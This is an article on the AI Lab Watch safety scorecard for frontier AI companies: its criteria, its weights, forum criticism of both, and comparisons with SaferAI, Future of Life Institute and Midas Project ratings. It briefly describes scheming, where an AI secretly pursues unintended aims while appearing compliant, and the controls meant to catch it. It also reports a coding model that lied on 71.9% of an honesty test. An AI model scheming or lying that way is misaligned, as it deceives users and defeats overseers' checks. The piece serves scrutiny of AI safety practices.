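# AI Lab Watch: its reception, its influence and how it compares with other ratings of AI companies' safety

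## What AI Lab Watch scored and how

AI Lab Watch was a website that rated the safety practices of frontier AI companies, often called "labs" in the field, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher worried that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, launched the site on 30 April 2024 and stopped maintaining it in September 2025. The site's main feature was a scorecard that gave each company a percentage for each safety practice on a list, plus an overall percentage.

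The facts for such a table are scattered across companies' technical reports, policies and blog posts. Stein-Perlman gathered them in one place and scored them numerically. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, both non-profits, also publish ratings of AI companies, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps trackers of what companies promised, did or changed.

### The 2024 scorecard

Stein-Perlman explained in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) that he collected actions frontier labs could take to make AI safer, then evaluated some of the labs against that list. He announced the result on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites used by many people who worry about AI risk. He had no funding or affiliation. Michael Keenan did most of the web development and friends gave advice, but the judgments were Stein-Perlman's own. He called the site a beta version, asked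 readers what was wrong or missing, and hoped to find an institution that would house it.

Stein-Perlman was also unsure what the site was for. When a reader asked about its purpose, he replied that the original goal had involved getting attention, but that he had realised some weeks earlier that he was not on track to get it. He had launched largely to learn from feedback whether to carry on. He had written the criteria and scored the companies himself, focusing on extreme risks. He thought a version built for public attention would focus less on existential risk and use criteria that most people could accept more easily. A credible organisation would stand behind it, and recognisable experts would do the scoring, ideally by a set process. He expected somebody else to make that version soon.

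AI Lab Watch scored labs on a list of criteria, each a single practice or fact that could earn a lab points. Stein-Perlman grouped the criteria into categories, and most of the later argument was about six of them.

- Deployment covered how a lab releases its models. Labs earned points for keeping their most powerful models private or offering them through an API, an interface through which customers use a model without ever holding a copy of it. A lab that published its models could earn some credit by naming a test result that would make it stop. The category also had criteria for particular countermeasures, such as checking who the customers are.
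- Risk assessment covered tests for dangerous capabilities, commitments to run them before release, and access for outside testers.
- Training included credit for work on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check, and for some voluntary commitments.
- Security was about how well a lab protects its models from theft.
- Internal governance took in a lab's legal form, its whistleblower policies and its use of non-disparagement agreements, contracts that stop people from criticising a company.
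- Alignment program credited labs for publishing research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend.

The 2024 scorecard included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Linch, a commenter on the launch post, observed that OpenAI and Anthropic came out as the least bad.

One exchange under that post shows how Stein-Perlman turned facts into scores. A reader pointed to a news report that only DeepMind had given the British government's AI safety institute access to a model before release, and suggested tracking this. Stein-Perlman answered that he already had a criterion for giving third parties access to test for dangerous capabilities. But as he understood it, DeepMind had shared only a version with its safety training and safety filters in place, from which testers can learn less about what the underlying model can do, so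 he did not think it deserved much credit. He made all such judgments on the site himself. After a request in the comments, he put the data into a spreadsheet that readers could copy and change to try their own weights.

### The 2025 scorecard

On 26 May 2025, Stein-Perlman announced a replacement in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025). He had redone the content from scratch and thought it was better and more current than the old content. Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, designed the new site. Visitors could click on a row to read about a category, a column to read about a company, or a cell to see the basis for a company's score in that category. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, who did some of the design, commented under the announcement that the numbers helped organise what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose and made it easier to see where to look.

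The new scorecard had seven categories. Risk assessment, which carried the most weight, covered whether companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. These tests included model evaluations, in which testers probe the model itself, and uplift experiments, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Companies were also expected to prepare to check whether a model will behave well when the stakes are high.

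Scheming risk prevention had the next-highest weight. An AI system is scheming if it secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to prepare for this especially in internal deployment, when a company uses a model for its own work. He thought a company that could not reliably prevent scheming should be ready to catch some scheming models and to safely use models that might be scheming.

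"Boosting safety research" rewarded companies for doing research on extreme risks, publishing it so that competitors could use it, and helping outside researchers with mentoring and deep access to models. Misuse prevention was about stopping customers from causing a catastrophe through an API, once models are capable of helping with one. Extreme security set a very high bar: by the time AI massively speeds up research and development, a company should be prepared to protect its code and model weights even from top-priority operations by the most capable hacking organisations in the world. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They have nothing to do with the weights in the scorecard.)

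The two categories with the least weight were risk information sharing and planning. Risk information sharing meant telling others about incidents, risks and capabilities while withholding some research that would make models more powerful. A company earned points for planning if it prepared for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and that safety turns out to be hard.

The table below gives the scores that AI Lab Watch (2025) displayed as current on 13 July 2025. DeepMind is Google's AI division, xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and DeepSeek is a Chinese developer.

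| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
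| Prep for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk info sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Weighted score | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Stein-Perlman kept revising the scores after July. By the time he stopped, he had raised Meta and xAI from 1% to 6% on risk assessment and OpenAI from 5% to 9% on misuse prevention, and had lowered DeepMind from 56% to 52% on safety research. With information sharing and planning left at their July values, the revised overall scores are 28% for Anthropic, 20% for DeepMind and 18% for OpenAI. The order of the seven companies stays the same.

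### How the weighted score works

A weight is the share of the overall score that a category contributes, and the seven weights add up to 100%. To get a company's weighted score, multiply its score in each category by the weight of that category and add up the results. For Anthropic in July 2025:

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14

= 11.88 + 0.63 + 9.52 + 1.44 + 0.36 + 2.80 + 0.84

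= 27.47, which rounds to 27%.

The same sum gives 21.03 for DeepMind and 17.40 for OpenAI, in line with the published totals. For DeepSeek it gives 1.54, while the site listed 1%, presumably because the category scores in the table are rounded. Each category score is also based on weighted criteria.

More than three quarters of Anthropic's total comes from risk assessment and safety research. Safety research accounts for 3.92 of Meta's 4.61 points, and information sharing accounts for 2.24 of xAI's 2.93. Scheming and extreme security together make up a third of the weight, but they added only 2.28 points to the total for DeepMind, which scored highest on both. Every company scored low in these two categories, which lowers all the totals but does little to separate them.

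The weights also determine how much a lead in one category affects the overall score. DeepMind beat Anthropic by 12 percentage points on planning, which changed the gap between their overall scores by 0.72 points, while Anthropic's 15-point lead on risk assessment changed it by 4.05. DeepMind led in three of the seven categories (scheming, security and planning) but finished more than six points behind Anthropic overall.

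Anthropic's 27% ranks it ahead of the other six companies when the scores are read as relative ratings. The score is much less flattering as an absolute rating of whether a company does well enough, because Anthropic earned only a little over a quarter of the available credit.

### The author's own caveats

On the site, Stein-Perlman described the weights and the scores on particular criteria as "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". When he announced the 2025 version, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information.

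Stein-Perlman weighted each criterion and category by both how important it currently was for safety and how much signal it provided. A practice could therefore matter a great deal and still get a modest weight if the evidence on it revealed little about what a company was really doing. The 12% for extreme security, for example, reflects both standards, not just how much he thought security mattered.

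He also warned that the criteria were not exhaustive and that some important variables were hard to measure. Much of that difficulty comes from his reliance on public information. A company that took a precaution without disclosing it could expect no credit, and one that described its precautions well might score higher than it deserved. Stein-Perlman had a partial answer to the first problem. In a May 2024 post for AI Lab Watch, he argued that a lab which identifies a good action should generally announce it and, where relevant, demonstrate that it is carrying it out. He argued that publicity makes the lab more likely to follow through and can prompt other labs to do the same. On that view, staying silent is a small failing, so a score that penalises it has some justification.

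The argument applies less well to security, because outsiders see little of how a company guards its models. When a commenter on the launch post said that Google's security was better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, Stein-Perlman shared the impression but knew of no objective criteria based on public information that would capture it. He had put disclaimers about this in at least four places, including the homepage, and he asked for suggestions.

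### The rest of the site

Stein-Perlman also built resources separate from the scorecard: a blog, a list of other people's scorecards, and pages that tracked companies' commitments and their policy advocacy. *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) summarises the advocacy. The blog's topics included companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Alongside the new scorecard he started a companion website, AI Safety Claims Analysis. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* describes it as almost the only analysis he knew of that examined companies' own tests for dangerous capabilities.

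In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced on the site that he was no longer maintaining it, though he might return to it or hand it to someone else. The scores there reflect his judgment of the companies in the summer of 2025 and don't account for models released since.

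## What forum readers and safety researchers said about the scores and weights

Nearly all the public comment on the scores appears in replies to Stein-Perlman's two announcements. Readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum discussed the 2024 launch at length, and a couple of them went through the criteria in detail. The 2025 scorecard drew eight comments on LessWrong, several about whether to show percentages at all. Many readers of both sites worry about AI risk, so the threads are poor evidence of what other people thought of the scorecard.

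### Support for the site

Many early comments simply thanked Stein-Perlman. Under his launch post, Ben West wrote that he had heard people discuss such a site for a while, but nobody had been willing to go through the pain of making it. Chris Leong called it a great project idea, and Nathan Young found it very easy to read.

On LessWrong, a commenter who had talked to Stein-Perlman about the project gave more specific reasons. The site put the facts in one place, and the commenter could imagine it becoming the default reference for arguments about whether labs behave responsibly. Critics often accuse people who worry about existential risk from AI of favouring Anthropic because of social ties. The commenter thought this accusation had some merit, because many of those people have only a shallow idea of how Anthropic differs from, say, OpenAI. In the commenter's view, a table of concrete differences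 would give them a firmer basis for judging the labs and help them decide which ones to pressure.

This only works if the table is free of the same favouritism. Anthropic did well on both scorecards, so a sceptical reader would want to know where its points came from. The praise in the threads would not help such a reader much, since most of it was for the idea and the effort rather than the accuracy of particular scores.

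### Dan Hendrycks's objections

Dan Hendrycks, commenting as Dan H, gave the most thorough criticism in one long comment on LessWrong and several short ones on the EA Forum. He wrote as someone from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

Stein-Perlman called the long comment very helpful and upvoted it. He said he had some factual disagreements, and offered to write a detailed defence if readers took the comment to mean that the project was full of mistakes. Several of the objections got no direct answer in the thread. The changes in the 2025 scorecard are the best evidence of what he thought of them, although his announcement does not link the changes to Hendrycks.

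Hendrycks thought the site was "highly fixated on rogue AIs", meaning systems that escape human control, although its stated scope, in its first sentence, was extreme risks in general. For instance, the risk assessment criteria seemed to him to prioritize scheming over biological catastrophe. He also found the criteria odd for someone focused on rogue AI. Many people with that concern believe about half the danger comes during training, when a model could escape, so he would have expected training to get half the priority. He would also have asked what each lab planned to do about AI systems that automate AI research.

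Stein-Perlman kept the focus in 2025 and was more open about it. On the AI Lab Watch homepage, he said he worried that powerful AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and he gave scheming a weight of 21% against 12% for misuse. The scheming weight didn't favour Anthropic. Removing that category and scaling up the other weights to total 100% increases Anthropic's lead over DeepMind from 6.4 points to 9.5.

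In the 2024 training category, a lab earned twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight as for red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. The lab did not have to use scalable oversight on the large models it released. Hendrycks called the scalable oversight criterion an "EA vibes check", after the effective altruism movement, and thought red teaming was easier to assess. He also complained of triple counting, because a lab that works on scalable oversight will tend to pick up points for scalable alignment and for its alignment program too. Work that earns points in three places makes up more of the total score than any one of the listed weights suggests.

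Hendrycks had a similar complaint about the site's claim that labs outside the leading few publish basically no alignment research. Meta had published dozens of papers that it called alignment, and some of them looked to him much like work on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model using written principles. He regarded such papers as general work to make models more capable, but he thought Stein-Perlman needed a test for what counts as alignment research that didn't depend on who wrote the paper.

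The 2025 scorecard had a single category for safety research, which removed much of the overlap. Meta scored 28% in that category. Safety research still made up more than a third of Anthropic's total, so scores continued to depend heavily on whose papers counted.

Hendrycks objected to giving labs points for voluntary commitments, which he called "easily breakable", but he was not entirely consistent about this. In the same comment he was surprised that Microsoft had only 1% for risk assessment, reasoning that it must be checking for the hazards listed in the voluntary commitments it had signed at the White House. On the EA Forum he wanted more credit for OpenAI's promise to give 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, a group working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

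Stein-Perlman replied that the promise was smaller than it sounded. He said OpenAI had committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, and that this might be quite little by 2027 at the rate the industry was growing. Hendrycks answered that OpenAI employees outside the team had complained that the team had too much computing power, though outsiders could not see those complaints. OpenAI disbanded the team soon afterwards, and a LessWrong commenter asked whether the company's alignment score should now drop to zero.

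Later events mostly support Hendrycks's distrust of promises rather than the exceptions he made. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach red lines. If a rating gives points for promises, someone has to keep it current and remove the points when a company drops a promise.

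Hendrycks thought the security scores seemed backward. He argued that good security takes years to build, and that the big technology companies have had to protect their cloud businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic were startups. Stein-Perlman agreed about Google but knew of no public, objective criteria that would show it. Hendrycks gave the example of hardware keys, which Google staff use to log in and other places do not use reliably. He wasn't sure what a good checklist would look like, but thought somebody could perhaps write one.

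In 2025 DeepMind scored slightly higher on security, with 5% to Anthropic's 3% and OpenAI's 0%. Microsoft, which also runs a very large cloud business, got 0%. By then the category's standards were so high that ordinary good security seems to have earned almost no credit, so the new scores don't show whether Google protects its models better today.

It seemed to Hendrycks that the internal governance scores depended heavily on whether a lab was a non-profit or a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. He thought public benefit corporation status mainly makes a company harder to sue. Older companies like Microsoft and Google have processes that stop a leader from deciding alone, and he considered their chief executives easier to fire than OpenAI's. But labs got no points for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. He read the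 scoring as giving 20% of the points for avoiding non-disparagement agreements and 30% for whistleblower policies, even though California law already protects whistleblowers.

Another commenter suggested a row for transparency, covering things like whether a company reports bad news about safety as well as good. Stein-Perlman asked what a company could publish to show that its safety culture was adequate, since he wanted criteria that people could evaluate objectively. The suggestions included anonymous staff surveys and regular reports on how much computing power each safety team gets. The 2025 scorecard has no governance category, but its category for sharing risk information covers part of what the commenter wanted.

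Hendrycks also wanted points for how companies respond to proposed laws. While working on SB 1047, his organisation had found some companies much more antagonistic than others, and he thought this probably separated good companies from bad ones better than the existing criteria did. Stein-Perlman said he would link to a good write-up of labs' lobbying if one existed, and perhaps defer to it. He later kept his own page on lobbying but did not make it a category in the 2025 scorecard.

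Overall, Hendrycks thought the site was "a little too quirky and not ecumenical enough" to generate social pressure. Stein-Perlman had already accepted on the EA Forum that a version for the public would need criteria that more people agree with.

Hendrycks also disliked the word "lab" in the name because it suggests a small project rather than a multibillion-dollar corporation. Other readers proposed alternatives as far-fetched as "AI Behemoth Watch". Stein-Perlman admitted that "company" was more accurate for most audiences, but he refused to choose a word just because it sounded scary. He kept the name, though the title of his 2025 announcement refers to "AI companies".

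### Open weights

Hendrycks's complaint about the deployment category led to the clearest concession in the thread. He said the criteria appeared to penalise any lab that releases its model weights for others to download, although such releases were "not clearly bad right now". He pointed out that Meta held back many of its image and video models because of deepfakes, so it was evidently weighing risks and benefits.

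A commenter who had given Stein-Perlman feedback before the launch first thought Hendrycks was wrong, then looked again and called the problem a bug. The category first gave credit to labs that said what risk assessment result would make them stop releasing weights. But the remaining criteria covered specific countermeasures, such as checking who the customers are, which a lab cannot consistently impose once anybody can download the model. Some of these were also not worth imposing for the low-risk models of 2024. A lab could therefore assess the risks well, release a harmless model for good reasons and still lose points. The commenter proposed giving credit for a credible plan to introduce the countermeasures once models become dangerous.

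Stein-Perlman agreed that the category was flawed. He had not put much effort into such cases because he didn't think fixing them would change any lab's score. He wrote that, in principle, a lab should get the points either for checking its customers now or for showing that it was ready to start at a sensible threshold. He also noticed that some of his text said the criteria required labs to keep weights private, which contradicted the intention. The commenter saw a problem with the proposed fix because it would let labs earn points just by saying they will do something, and thought labs should have to demonstrate actual security.

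The 2025 scorecard avoided part of this problem by assessing misuse prevention only for models that companies offer through an API. Meta and DeepSeek, which both release weights, scored 0% in that category. After AI Lab Watch ended, the French developer Mistral made the same complaint about the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. It told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts like its own (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral argued that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need.

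### Incentives and first place

Linch accepted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's activities were the least bad, but was unsure how much those activities matter, because a lab can do "kind of reasonable" things while its position in the industry pushes it towards danger. Linch thought OpenAI and Anthropic were in a really bad position in this respect. DeepMind, by contrast, belongs to a large company with many other sources of revenue, and its staff hold stock whose value mostly wouldn't depend on AI, at least in the short term. Linch also mentioned Meta's alleged strategy of turning large language models into a cheap commodity.

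Nobody in the thread proposed a way to score this. Doing so would be difficult because people disagree about which corporate structures make a lab more careful. Hendrycks and Stein-Perlman, for example, had already reached different conclusions about public benefit corporations. The internal governance category, which came closest to the subject, disappeared in 2025.

In response to the hope that the site would become a default reference, a LessWrong commenter feared that readers would treat the scores as absolute ratings instead of relative ones. Stein-Perlman had listed some things that would be good for labs to do and compared labs on them. He had not said that a lab above some percentage was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, or that it was responsible to be building ever more powerful AI. The top-ranked lab could still pose a risk that reasonable people would find unacceptable. In 2025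 the best company on scheming, the risk to which Stein-Perlman gave the second-highest weight, scored only 8%.

### Whether the percentages mean anything

When Stein-Perlman announced the 2025 scorecard, he said he did not feel great about the numbers. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the website had so many of them and said the presentation seemed much more about scores than information. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute. He knew of no design that would play them down and keep their value, and he thought more cautious alternatives would fail to convey a lot of real information.

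Habryka, who had defended the numbers as a guide to the text, suggested that readers start with the categories where companies differ most, or with unusually high and low scores. Matt Bamberger found it useful to be able to click through to the details, though it took him a moment to work out how.

Anders Lindström liked the breakdown of each company's position but thought it "silly to give a score based on guesswork". Many readers disagreed, so he asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, but nobody replied.

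OpenAI's 37% for safety research means that, in Stein-Perlman's judgment, it earned 37% of the credit available on his list for that category. The score isn't a probability, and a company with half the credit isn't necessarily half as safe. Small differences also mean little, since Stein-Perlman's own revisions in the summer of 2025 moved several category scores by four or five points. A gap as large as the one between Anthropic's 68% and OpenAI's 37% is much harder to attribute to guesswork, unless the criteria themselves are flawed.

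### What happens when the weights change

One of the first requests in 2024 came from a commenter who wanted to test this kind of doubt by seeing what would happen if, for example, scalable alignment counted for more or Meta got 0% for training. Stein-Perlman released a spreadsheet in response. Some of its overall scores were a point higher than those on the site, which he said was probably because the site rounded down.

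The same exercise can be done with the 2025 scores. With equal weights, a company's overall score is the average of its seven category scores, which is (44 + 3 + 68 + 12 + 3 + 35 + 14) ÷ 7 = 25.6 for Anthropic and 141 ÷ 7 = 20.1 for DeepMind.

A harder test is to favour planning, where DeepMind beat Anthropic by 26% to 14%. If planning gets half the total weight and the other six categories share the rest in their old proportions, their weights shrink to 0.50 ÷ 0.94, or about 53%, of what they were. Anthropic's points from those six categories fall from 26.63 to 14.2, and planning adds 7, for a total of 21.2. DeepMind gets 10.4 points from the six categories and 13 from planning, for a total of 23.4.

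| Company | Published weights | Equal weights | Planning at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27.5 | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| DeepMind | 21.0 | 20.1 | 23.4 |
| OpenAI | 17.4 | 15.4 | 9.3 |
| Meta | 4.6 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| xAI | 2.9 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, the top three companies keep their order and Meta and xAI tie. With the heavy weight on planning, DeepMind comes first and Microsoft passes xAI because of a single percentage point. In both cases, OpenAI stays third, far ahead of the other four companies, and DeepSeek stays last.

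Only a large change in the weights would move Anthropic out of first place. If the other categories kept their relative proportions, planning would have to rise from 6% of the total weight to about 39% for DeepMind to catch up. Second place is less secure, because OpenAI would pass DeepMind if information sharing rose from 8% to about 23%. No choice of weights could put OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft or DeepSeek first, since Anthropic scored higher than all five in every category.

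Objections to Stein-Perlman's weights were therefore weaker than objections to his criteria, because changing the weights can only redistribute credit among the things he chose to score. For example, if he had found a way to measure everyday security, as Hendrycks wanted, and DeepMind had scored 50 points higher than Anthropic on it, the new category would have needed only about 11% of the total weight to bring DeepMind level with Anthropic.

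## How other ratings of AI companies work and what they found

SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project judge many of the companies Stein-Perlman judged, but look at different things. SaferAI scores what companies promise in their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade a much wider range of evidence, and the Midas Project records whether companies keep, break or rewrite their promises.

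### SaferAI's risk-management ratings

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies that had done so on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Its authors all worked at SaferAI, which is based in France.

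Under this approach, a company first identifies risks, including ones nobody has listed yet, and works out how each could lead to harm. It then sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. It might express this as an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for biological weapons.

Such risks are hard to measure directly, so the company chooses two measurable substitutes. One is a sign of danger, such as a test result, and the other is the level of protection the company must have once a model reaches that result. If it can't provide that protection, it should stop developing or deploying the model until it can. It also needs people who are clearly responsible for these decisions and others who check their work.

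SaferAI divides the criteria into four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (the protections themselves) and risk governance. Each dimension makes up a quarter of the overall score, and the researchers weight the criteria within it by how important they think each one is.

A criterion gets 0% if the framework does not mention it, 10% if the framework barely mentions it, and 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% as the treatment becomes more complete. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

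SaferAI calculates a company's total score by combining weighted scores on individual criteria. In a sheet of these criteria that the Future of Life Institute (2025) used as evidence for its own index, Anthropic scored 50% for covering the risks known from the literature and 10% for explaining which risks it left out. The two criteria counted equally, so Anthropic got 30% for classifying known risks. That result counted for 40% of its risk identification score, which counted for a quarter of the total.

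Stelling and colleagues gave these scores:

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
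| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural in a field with so little experience of managing risk. To test whether companies could do better now, it calculates what a company would score if it matched the best company on each criterion. The result was 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

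G42, the AI company in the United Arab Emirates that placed third, had help from SaferAI in writing its framework, as the authors disclose. Working with the people who wrote the criteria gave G42 an obvious advantage over companies that didn't. That doesn't mean the authors scored it generously, since they publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

A bigger limitation is that SaferAI scores only the text of companies' frameworks. Its first ratings, in 2024, also counted research papers and system cards (the reports that companies publish about particular models). In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which introduced those ratings, SaferAI used a five-point scale and found every company far below the "strong" level, which meant a score above 4. Stelling and colleagues dropped the other documents because a framework is a lasting commitment, while a paper may describe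 something a company did once. They also wanted to avoid favouring companies that publish a lot.

As a result, scores will be too low for a company with good precautions and a thin framework, and too high for one that ignores its detailed framework. The criteria also assess only whether a process exists on paper, so a company could earn credit for defining a danger threshold set too high to detect any danger.

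The scores are also somewhat out of date. They cover the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

### The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth, came out in July 2026 and graded nine companies. It has 37 indicators in six domains:

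- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers.
- Current harms (9) includes results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) follows SaferAI's four dimensions.
- Existential safety (4) covers strategy for controlling very powerful AI, monitoring of models inside the company, and safety research.
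- Governance and accountability (4) covers legal structure and whistleblowing.
- Information sharing (10) includes transparency about how models should behave, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

The institute's staff collect public evidence for each indicator and send the companies a survey, which had 35 questions in 2026. They give the evidence and the survey responses to a panel of seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Each reviewer grades the domains closest to their expertise, from A+ (worth 4.3) down to F (worth 0), and decides how much each indicator matters. A company's score in each domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

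The reviewers have no fixed weights within a domain, but each domain makes up one sixth of the final average, so existential safety counts as much as information sharing. Stein-Perlman, by contrast, gave scheming alone 21% and risk information sharing 8%.

The table compares the July 2026 results with those in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are Chinese developers.

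| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) |

Some of these changes are too small to mean much. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points. If one of six reviewers marks a company a full letter lower in one domain, the company's overall score falls by 1/6 × 1/6, or about 0.03. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators between the editions. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

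xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point, which is harder to dismiss. But xAI also failed to return the survey in 2026, for the first time since the index began. The five companies that did return it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. Companies that care about safety may be more willing to answer, but answering also earns credit directly under one indicator and gives reviewers more information for others. Not answering could therefore lower a company's grade without any change in how it treats its models.

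### Criticism of the index

The institute campaigns on AI as well as rating AI companies. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. One indicator in its index is whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about the ban.

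This probably has little effect on the ranking. If reviewers weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, the endorsement and survey indicators together would make up 2/10 × 1/6, or about 3%, of the overall score. A company that went from F to A+ on both would gain 0.14 points, which is less than Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI.

The institute's main safeguard is the outside panel. Its press release for the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), described the reviewers as independent. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. These criteria protect against financial ties to the companies, but not against shared opinions about AI policy. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute also openly aims to influence companies.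 Its two-page summary of the July 2026 index gives "creating reputational pressure" as part of the purpose.

Other criticism concerns the limits of an overall grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed to a contradiction: Anthropic ranked first even though the panel had criticised its military work, including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the system had been used.

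Both judgments can appear in the same index because it averages its scores. Military use is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would contribute about 2% of the total. Anthropic's grade for current harms rose from C+ to B- in the edition that introduced the military use indicator. An average does not reflect the view that one kind of conduct should disqualify a company.

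Stelling and colleagues argued that most existing ratings are not explicitly connected to established risk management and do not provide numerical baselines for measuring progress on specific practices. The institute has partly addressed the lack of baselines by keeping 35 indicators from the previous edition. Its reviewers can still weigh those indicators differently each time, so a changed grade may reflect a change in their priorities.

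The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It also says that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety practice.

### The Midas Project's trackers

The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker follows the promises companies made at the 2024 summit. They had agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The tracker grades each company on the quality of its commitments as written and, where there is evidence, on whether it has carried them out.

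When the deadline arrived, the Midas Project reported that companies had fallen short. In its press release, published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, it also credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing misuse in biological weapons and cybersecurity, and the risk of models acting autonomously or deceptively. xAI had published only a draft, which Gallagher later described in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as mostly placeholders. xAI's fuller version came six months late.

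The Watchtower logs changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, but doesn't give companies an overall grade. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project in 2026, described several of the Watchtower's findings.

Under its August 2025 framework, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replied that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do.

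SaferAI gave xAI 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A written threshold earns credit in a rating of documents, but the rater could not tell from the text that the company was about to exceed it.

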